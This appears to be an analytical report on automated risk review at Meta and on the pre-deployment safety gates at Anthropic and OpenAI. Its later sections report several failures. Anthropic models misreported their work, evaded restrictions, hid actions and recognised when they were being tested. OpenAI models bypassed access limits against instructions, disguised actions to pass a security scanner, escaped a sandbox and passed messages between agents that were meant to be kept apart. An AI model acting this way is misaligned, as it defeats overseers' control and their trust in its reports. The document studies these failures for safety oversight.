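In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization, more than 100 of them according to press reports cited in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. That article and Shibu's (2025) *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* both rely on Business Insider, which obtained a memo from Protti to staff. Protti wrote that a "more consistent and automated process" had replaced bespoke manual reviews and produced more accurate and reliable results, so "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did."

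GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists product risk program managers among those affected. If they did similar work to the privacy program manager in the advertisement, Meta was cutting the people who brought departments together to argue about a project.

The cuts were small compared with the planned automation. A hundred people would be about 3% of the 3,000 who worked mainly on privacy, while Meta planned to automate up to 90% of assessments. Most privacy staff may never have reviewed products, or Meta may have moved many reviewers to other work.

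Radical Compliance doubts that AI was the main reason for the layoffs. The published parts of the memo mention consistent and automated processes, which a company can build without AI, and Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. The blog adds that chief executives may use AI as cover for layoffs they already wanted, and that the affected teams seem to be those responsible for complying with the FTC settlement.

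The FTC order gives those teams little protection. Meta can remove its chief privacy officer for product only if a majority of an independent board committee agrees, but the reviewers below that officer have no such safeguard.

### A wider review with fewer people in it

Meta gave its fullest public account of the new system in March 2026. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti writes that Meta is turning its privacy review into a company-wide risk review that also covers safety and security. Meta wants a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". AI fills in some of the paperwork, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems.

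The review's official scope therefore grew while its default reviewer changed from a person to a machine. Meta now reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, up 29% from 1,400 in the previous edition. The newer count covers a wider kind of review, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the wider scope may also come from combining separate reviews, because Meta already had people reviewing features for violent and misleading content.

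Widening the review's official scope doesn't guarantee that anyone examines more kinds of fault. In the old process, a privacy specialist could raise a safety concern that nobody had listed. In the new process, a safety concern gets attention if a requirement covers it, if the AI flags it, or if somebody decides to call in an expert.

Protti writes that AI usually does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy. The experts probably check only a sample, or certain kinds of decision, because if they checked all 1,800 reviews a month, manual work would still be the default. Protti doesn't say how many they check.

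### Meta's case for automation

Meta's best argument is that many privacy reviews never needed human judgment. Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov imagine a company that makes programmers answer a questionnaire about their software tests and send specialists screenshots to inspect, when it would be much easier to run the tests automatically. They say privacy reviews tend to end up the same way, with people inspecting screenshots to confirm that a deletion tool works.

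An older failure at Facebook shows the kind of error automated checks could catch. Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, was supposed to let them talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC found that from June 2018 to July 2019, coding errors let some children into group chats with unapproved contacts. The rule was clear, so a reviewer reading a description of the app could easily have approved it, but a program that repeatedly tried to add unapproved contacts might have found the error within minutes.

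Automation should also make decisions more consistent, since two teams with the same kind of project get the same requirements instead of ones that depend on the reviewer. When a law changes, Meta can update a requirement once and apply it to every later project. Protti argues that AI can warn developers while they are still writing the code, when changes are easier to make, and that experts who no longer spend hours on intake forms can concentrate on hard cases. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work, but that people still need to check the systems.

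Meta also told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. These audits are a valuable safeguard, but they are better for measuring the error rate than for stopping individual mistakes. Suppose the system makes 1,620 decisions a month, which is 90% of 1,800, and 1% of them are seriously wrong. An audit of 100 random decisions would find about one of the 16 bad ones. The auditors would also need to examine the product itself, because they could easily miss whatever the product team left out of the questionnaire if they only reread the answers.

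### What the critics fear

Krieger told NPR that self-assessments at Meta had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger said automation could be useful, but the quality of review would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. A former Meta executive worried that products would launch with less scrutiny and less opposition. An AI system may identify a risk as well as a person does, but it doesn't provide the same opposition. The product team can mark the risk as resolved and move on, whereas a colleague can keep objecting and take the dispute to an executive.

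A questionnaire also limits what the reviewer learns. Suppose a team builds a feature that shows users which of their friends are nearby. The team reports on the form that the feature uses location data, and the system responds with requirements on consent and deletion. Software can check both. But an abusive former partner could use the feature to find someone, even if the code meets every requirement. The review will catch this only if the form includes a question about abuse or the AI identifies the risk itself. Meta's newer tools can also read proposals and code, which makes this criticism weaker than it was in 2025, but code doesn't show everything about how people will use a product.

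*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the privacy group EPIC, argues more broadly that AI can only repeat patterns from past assessments, so it can't identify new risks and will copy Meta's past willingness to approve harmful products. The claim about new risks is too strong, given the authentication bug that Anthropic's AI reviewer caught. The claim about copying past approvals is more persuasive, especially since Meta turns past decisions into requirements. If experts were too lenient once, the system could repeat their mistake in hundreds of later projects.

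Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's most disturbing example is an internal Meta policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A tool trained on the decision to allow this would be dangerous, but human review had failed too, since legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the policy, as had the company's chief ethicist. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji conclude that companies should have to publish their risk assessments so that outsiders can examine them, which would help whether a person or a machine wrote them.

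### What regulators still require

Meta's arrangement was different in Europe. Allyn and Bond report an internal announcement that the company's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union. They don't report Meta's reason, but EU law is a likely one. Meta's Irish subsidiary is legally responsible for EU users' data, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks, as Meta noted in comments to the British regulator Ofcom. If product teams in California had the final say, the Irish company would find it hard to show regulators that it was in control.

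This limits who can decide but doesn't guarantee human review. The announcement, as NPR describes it, didn't rule out the Irish headquarters using automated tools too.

In Britain, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), a letter from 24 organizations and experts, urged Ofcom to declare that automated risk assessments would not normally be "suitable and sufficient", the standard in the country's online safety law. Ofcom told reporters that it was considering their concerns. According to Figueiredo, it added that the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it. Signing makes them answerable for the assessment and so gives them a reason to read it, but a signature, like a silent approval in code review, doesn't prove that they did.

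The American limit is weaker on human review but stronger on records. Meta must document every decision, and the assessor can't base any finding mainly on managers' assurances. In 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. This would have given an outsider a veto over launches. Two years later, Meta reduced its own privacy teams' power to delay them.

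Meta has fought the proposal in court ever since. MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data* reports that a judge ruled he had no jurisdiction over the settlement, but an appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026), the government opposed Meta's renewed request in April 2026. The dispute is about whether the FTC may change the order, so the 2020 rules still apply.

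### Evidence since the change

There appear to be no public data on the results of the automated process. Protti writes that "the results are clear" but gives no error rates, audit findings or comparison with human reviewers. Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov say in their summary that reviews are now faster and more effective, but they also give no figures. Meta has disclosed much more about its automated code review, including rates of reverts and incidents.

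Privacy and safety failures are harder to count than crashes. Still, Meta could publish how often auditors overturn an automated decision, how often product teams ask for a human reviewer, and how many projects it rejects or changes. The FTC can already request the quarterly reports, which list every privacy decision, so it could compare outcomes before and after the change.

Regulators have taken other action against Meta, but nothing public connects it to the automated reviews, and any of the problems involved could have arisen under human review. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a settlement with 52 attorneys general over harm to young users. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, restrict teenagers' use of its platforms, and accept an independent auditor. The litigation over social media's effects on young people began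 in 2022, well before the automation. In December 2026 the European Union accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (AFP, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026). Two US senators are also investigating its smart glasses over privacy (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*).

The next outside assessment should be more informative. The first covered a period that ended in April 2021, and later ones cover two years each. If the schedule hasn't changed, the current period began in April 2025, as Meta was expanding the automated process, and will end in April 2027. The assessor then has 60 days to finish. Under the order, Meta must send the assessment to the FTC but doesn't have to publish it.

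## Anthropic's checks before staff use a new model

Meta reviews a product before it reaches the public. An AI model can do damage earlier, because the developer's staff often begin using it weeks before its release, a stage known as internal deployment. They let the model write code, run commands and start experiments on company computers, often without watching every step. A model that misbehaves there could leak secrets or spoil research.

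Until February 2026, Anthropic staff could start using a new version of its Claude models once the tests during training looked acceptable, with no separate gate. Then Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company later offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's abilities and risks, describes a new step. For 24 hours, only a small group could test the first usable version, and Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model acts on a computer instead of just answering questions.

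Anthropic introduced a review before staff could use the model, to reduce the risk that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers don't intend, would act against the company from inside its own systems. The model passed, and staff got access on February 24. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an outside analysis, calls the new review an important detail that others overlooked. OpenAI has since introduced its own reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

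### A dozen tests in one day

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen assessments at the same time. Some checked whether the model could evade safeguards or deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Another measured how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down, because human and automated monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. The team also gave it a week of real prompts that staff had sent to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get it to steal the company's most important cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

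The team could do so much in a day partly because software did much of the testing. The broadest test was an automated behavioral audit, in which one AI model investigates another. The investigator model starts from a short description of a scenario, such as a user who wants help with fraud or a task that tempts the model under test to take a reckless shortcut. It writes the instructions, plays the user, and usually invents the results when the model under test uses a tool. It can also rewind a conversation and try something else, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then reads the session and scores it on several dozen measures, including deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse.

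The full audit has about 1,150 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Two investigator models each run every scenario, so testing one model takes about 2,300 sessions. If a person needed an hour to run and score each session, the audit would take about 290 people an eight-hour day.

Anthropic already ran these audits regularly during training, so for the new gate it only needed a version fast enough that researchers would put up with the wait. The company's full assessment of Mythos Preview, published in April, also took many hundreds of hours of expert time, and people read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, so very little of that work would fit into a day.

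The team combined its findings into a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block. The leaders had one day and one summary, so they depended heavily on whoever wrote it. This gave the alignment and security staff considerable real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. But research leaders kept the final decision, and they presumably want their teams to have the best model. Because the team recommended going ahead, the episode doesn't show what leaders would do with a recommendation to stop.

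### What the check missed

The assessment found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent goals of its own. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure. The assessment also found some warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor detecting it, and it sometimes misrepresented its own work, for instance by reporting steps it had not carried out.

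The most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored use by staff. Early versions of the model sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, got around restrictions, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents. It is fairly confident that these were attempts to complete the user's task by unacceptable means, not steps toward a hidden aim. It changed the training several times in response, and nearly all the incidents involved versions from before those changes. The company admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it let staff use them, although its monitoring of training had shown loosely similar behavior.

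Anthropic gives three reasons for the miss. One is that long tasks are hard to simulate and the worst behavior is rare. It is hard for an investigator model to convincingly simulate hours of work on a networked computer, and it would have to do so many times to find a rare failure. If a failure occurs in one session out of 10,000, then 2,300 sessions have only about a 21% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 sessions. Anthropic's monitoring found clear attempts at concealment in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. Even at one in a million, a 95% chance would take about three million sessions. An investigator that deliberately provokes bad behavior should do better than random sampling, but only if its scenarios resemble the situations in which the failure happens.

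Another reason is that a small test group, though it protects the company, sees far fewer kinds of work than the whole staff will give the model. The last is that the 24-hour deadline encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic concluded afterward that it should have tried its tests on an earlier version of the model to find problems with the tests, which suggests that testers spent some of the 24 hours getting them to work.

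A longer window would not have fixed everything, because most of the tests measure how often a model misbehaves under given conditions. On those measures, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. Anthropic compares the new model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up much more dangerous climbs. Total harm depends on the failure rate, the amount of use and the damage per failure, and a test of the model alone measures only part of this. If a new model fails half as often, but staff give it four times as much unsupervised work and each failure does three times the damage, the expected harm is six times as high.

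Anthropic still thinks the check was worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models. That seems right, since a company would want to discover on the first day that a model is willing to steal its own weights. The company is also adding tests that run inside its real coding tools. Some of these tests now start from real sessions that went wrong with earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that this biases the results, because a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look safer, though it thinks the effect was small in this case. The people who run the gate become better at catching familiar failures than new ones, a problem that is milder here than at Meta, whose review turns past decisions into requirements.

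In practice, the second line of defense was the most important. Automated monitoring, which reads transcripts of staff sessions afterward, caught many of these behaviors. It detects a failure only after it has happened, so it protects the company well against harm that people can undo but poorly against leaks. Anthropic (2026) also corrected its separate account of the model's alignment risk three days after publishing it, to clarify that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system.

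### Claude as investigator, judge and reviewer

Anthropic uses its own models for much of the work in these assessments. In the past, it always used a version of an older Claude model as the investigator, because a model might grade itself too leniently. But Mythos Preview was far better than older models at drawing out surprising behavior, so Anthropic ran the audit twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, including when Mythos Preview was the model being tested.

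If Mythos Preview favored itself, the second audit should have made it look better next to older models than the first did. Anthropic found the same overall trends in both audits. No measure showed Mythos Preview scoring significantly worse than an older model in one audit and significantly better than that same model in the other. The company concluded that there was no sign of the model favoring itself.

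This is useful evidence, but a judge could be biased without reversing any rankings. Suppose the old model scores 2.5 for deception, where lower is better, and Opus 4.6 gives Mythos Preview a 2. If Mythos Preview gave itself a 1, that would be half the score Opus 4.6 gave it, but it would still beat the old model in both audits, and the overall trends would stay the same. Both judges also come from the same company and had similar training, so they may have the same blind spots. If neither recognizes some subtle kind of manipulation, they will agree on a wrong score.

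Using judge models from other companies helps with the second problem. Anthropic has published a simpler version of its audit, called Petri, and used it to compare models from several developers. Anthropic and OpenAI models ran the investigations, and the scores were averages from three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An early version of Mythos Preview scored at or near the top for safety. However, Petri's 362 investigations used only simulated users and tools, so they were even less like the long sessions in which the trouble occurred.

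Anthropic doesn't publish its full set of scenarios. Published scenarios could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognize the test. This is a good reason for secrecy, but most outsiders then have to trust that the scenarios are good.

Claude also reviews the arguments that people build on these results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a short section with Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. A model can be a good critic of an argument, and Anthropic's AI code reviewer has found faults that engineers missed. But Claude's approval adds little support to this assessment, because the assessment is about whether Claude models are trustworthy, and an untrustworthy model might well approve it too.

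Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that an automated search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. A testing partner had set up exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, and the models were told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake connected the exercises to the real internet. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search for transcripts that might be relevant, scanned about 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, a research organization that evaluates risks from AI models, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found the fourth incident.

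Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Simple software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No human team could have searched so much material, so the wider coverage is a benefit of automated review. But the first search was also automated, and its gap came to light only after a request from outside.

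The fourth incident, in January 2026, also shows a limit of the 24-hour window. It happened during a test of an early version of Opus 4.6, and a gate before staff use doesn't protect anyone from harm a model does during testing.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the test less informative. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during their main set of behavioral tests. In about 29% of transcripts, they found signs that the model had privately considered that it might be in a test. They had not applied this method to earlier models, so they couldn't say whether the problem was growing.

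The model considered the possibility that it was being tested 29% of the time. Anthropic judges this low enough, together with its other evidence, to give a reasonably complete picture. The figure doesn't measure how often the model changed its behavior as a result. Even 100% would be harmless if the model behaved the same either way, but 29% could be enough to conceal a dangerous habit if the model hid it whenever it suspected a test and those were the cases that would have revealed it.

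During the 24-hour window, the team ran a second version of the audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. If the model behaves much worse in that version, the ordinary results overstate how well it behaves. If not, those results are more believable, although the suppression may also affect the model's behavior in other ways.

Outside testers were more cautious about their own results. They checked whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research, and it never started any sabotage on its own. When the conversation already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version continued them in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the model correctly told real use from imitations 78% of the time. The testers warned that a model this good at spotting tests may behave differently when it has a real opportunity,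 so the finding that it never started sabotage needed careful interpretation.

METR (2026) had raised the same concern about the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from that model was very low, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. A company has no such evidence when it decides whether to let its staff use a model for the first time.

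### METR's verdict on the risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was written as practice and reviewed by colleagues and by METR. The August 2026 edition is much more elaborate. On misalignment, it argues that the models probably can't do much in secret, that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of what remained. The second claim rests only partly on behavioral tests, and also on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained the new ones. The August edition also has a section on the review before internal deployment, so that review seems to have become a regular part of the process.

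In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for its next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to say that alignment risk was "very low" instead of "low". By August it had intentionally raised the rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page risk report, lists this increase among the main changes since February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect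 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is more worrying than a disagreement about the rating. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, the protection shrinks with every better model, even if Anthropic's tests keep giving the same good results. This also matters for the window before staff use, because later monitoring caught the behavior that checks in that window missed.

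The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If a harsh review is published when the company could have blocked it, that is fairly good evidence that the company didn't control the result. But Anthropic's right to block or cut a review could still discourage future reviewers from being harsh, even though it didn't use that right this time.

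METR had more access for a second assessment, on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but the restrictions mattered more there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusions but cannot judge most of the best evidence for them.

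METR agreed in its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low for models as of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the corresponding section in the February report, which it thought did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

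Time limits affected other outside checks too. METR (2026) called its pre-release review of Claude Mythos 5.1 preliminary. It had ten business days to test the model, received no payment, and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the text, which METR then approved. Another outside tester, Andon Labs, could examine only an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it regretted this.

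More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on such tests, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Anthropic responds that its assessments don't share prompts, software or detailed scenarios with its training. That prevents simple memorization, but the company also changed the training in response to bad behavior it observed, so the final model's good results on related tests are weaker evidence about misbehavior that nobody has seen yet.

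### A policy with fewer binding promises

Anthropic was loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs its gates as a whole, while it was adding a gate for its staff. The policy sets out how the company will manage the dangers of more capable models. Anthropic published the third version on February 24, 2026, the day staff got access to Mythos Preview, though the timing may be a coincidence.

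*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies professionally. Calvin objects that the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. He adds that a second, weaker framework, which Anthropic created alongside the policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends both documents by arguing that Anthropic needs flexibility.

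The policy now mostly requires explanation. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, and if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis. This makes the policy closer to an advisory check than a blocking one. It also leaves gaps, because Anthropic decides whether a model that only staff use poses significant extra risks and so must be covered in a report. The February report covered models only up to Opus 4.6, so the public first saw an assessment of Mythos Preview in April, six weeks after staff began using it.

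The policy also lets Anthropic revise its own thresholds, which puts it in a different position from a gate owner who has to meet a fixed one. Between February and August it revised the thresholds for two kinds of danger, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold. In April, the one for AI research was a pace that compresses two years of progress into one, and it is hard to tell when a company has reached that pace.

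Some evidence supports Amodei's defense. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release at considerable cost, and it says the policy did not require this. The 24-hour window was also the company's own idea. Its voluntary gates have therefore become stricter while its binding ones have become weaker. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the company behaves when holding back a model would cost it much more, such as when a rival is about to release a better one. Binding commitments exist for that situation, although a company that writes its own commitments can also repeal them.

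### A higher bar or a longer wait

In November 2026 Anthropic announced several more delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents them as first steps toward rules he would like to see in law, including independent auditing and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, focuses on a separate delay in training the next model.

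| What Anthropic holds back | How long | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Mythos Preview in agentic tools | 24 hours | A team runs about a dozen tests and research leadership accepts its recommendation |
| Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days | The 14 days pass |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Security and alignment improve |
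| General release of new frontier models | No fixed date | Filters against misuse improve |

The third row contains the clearest claim of a higher bar. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The bar has risen if Anthropic would wait past January should it still not meet the standard. If training starts in January regardless, the company has mainly gained time, which its staff may still use well. The words "at least" leave both possibilities open.

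Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) considers the announcement a step in the right direction but far too small. Using its model, the group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because Amodei is describing how much the delay sets Anthropic back and Lifland is describing its effect on the world. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

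The 14-day wait is the step most like the original window, and it could fix one of the window's main weaknesses. Suppose staff use a new model for other work during the wait and produce 100,000 monitored sessions a day. A serious failure that happens once in a million sessions would have about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day and a 75% chance of appearing within 14 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why even two weeks of ordinary use could reveal failures that a dozen hurried tests can't.

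The wait protects capabilities research better than it protects staff's other uses of the model, because the sessions that provide the evidence also expose the company to the failure. Capabilities research also probably includes many of the longest and least supervised tasks, the kind that the February tests handled worst. If Anthropic keeps the model away from those tasks for 14 days, it will learn little about how the model behaves in them until the wait is over.

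A model also cannot fail a waiting period. The February window was short, but it ended with a recommendation that could have been negative. Anthropic could make failure possible in the longer wait too by deciding in advance which findings would extend it and letting someone outside research leadership judge whether they had occurred.

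## OpenAI's checks before training, staff use and release

OpenAI automated much of its safety testing to keep up with frequent releases. Just over a year later, it was adding safety gates, halting some of its training and holding back a finished model. Because the same company did both, the order of events gives some evidence of whether cheaper review led to the new gates.

### Faster tests in 2025

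OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company revised it in April 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and so needed tests it could repeat just as often. It had built a growing set of automated tests, and experts would still do "deep dives" to check that these tests measured the right things.

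OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Executives have the formal authority to accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

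OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not add much to the overall danger.

Shortly before the revision, the Financial Times and other outlets claimed that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes Johannes Heidecke, who led the preparedness work, as saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That sounds more like a defense of shorter testing than a denial. The defense may be fair, since software can run through thousands of routine questions overnight, but it can't replace a tester who needs several weeks to think of a new one.

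The 2025 revision also changed which abilities the gate covered. OpenAI would closely track a dangerous ability only if it met five criteria, including that the company could measure it. OpenAI removed persuasion, such as the use of models in influence operations, from the framework and dealt with it through usage rules and investigations instead. The ability to work alone for long periods and the tendency to undermine safeguards, both of which caused trouble in 2026, became "research categories" that OpenAI would study but not yet track in full.

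OpenAI's framework warns that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder to manage. It therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before staff use such a model on a large scale, though a small trial among staff could begin without them.

By May 2026 OpenAI had a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy California and European Union law. It covers much smaller harms than the first, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI's own first policy had dropped, though the company calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI may not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, but the policy applies to staff use only in some cases.

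### A long-running model in staff use

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes what went wrong.

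Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way past the limits on outside access, then posted its results on a public website, although staff had told it to report only inside the company. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results there. In another case, a security scanner blocked it from accessing other systems' private solutions, so it disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It openly explained the disguise in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

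The tests OpenAI already ran before staff use had missed these failures. Its controls also checked one action at a time, and a series of steps that each looked acceptable could add up to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it runs. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The employee who wants the task finished therefore makes the decision. Tencent has a second reviewer confirm that a scanner's alarm is false, but OpenAI mentions no such check here.

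To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, though OpenAI gives no numbers, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. If the set had contained 20 cases, finding no serious misses would still be consistent with a true rate of serious misses as high as 14%. One of the misses rated "low-severity" was a command to shut down every process that the model had permission to stop. That rating was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it ran.

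Limited access then resumed, and OpenAI reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. The company had quickly closed the public post, but other researchers had already seen the leaked method, and they used it in a series of record-setting entries to the benchmark. The leak probably did the world no harm, since it was only a better method for training small models.

### The Hugging Face breach and two pauses

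A much worse failure happened at about the same time, while OpenAI was testing hacking skills. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes it in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of OpenAI's safeguards, drawing on the company's own report. A research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart also passed messages to one another through a shared internal service. That service failed on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The company later called the breach a "warning shot".

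OpenAI had a monitoring tool that could have detected what the model was trying to do. According to 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admitted that the company had not applied the tool to this test because it had underestimated the model. Researchers took about a week to discover the breach. People may skip even a cheap check if no rule requires it.

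On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the breach and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also links the pause to the escaped model and reports that the company shifted resources toward safety.

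Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Before the largest run, it planned to train and test on a smaller scale to check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

The August pause was only partly a new gate. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating alone would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified the safeguards. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to receive that rating. The rating meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. But in August the evidence was still preliminary, and Pachocki said that some of the new protections went beyond the framework, which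 OpenAI would revise.

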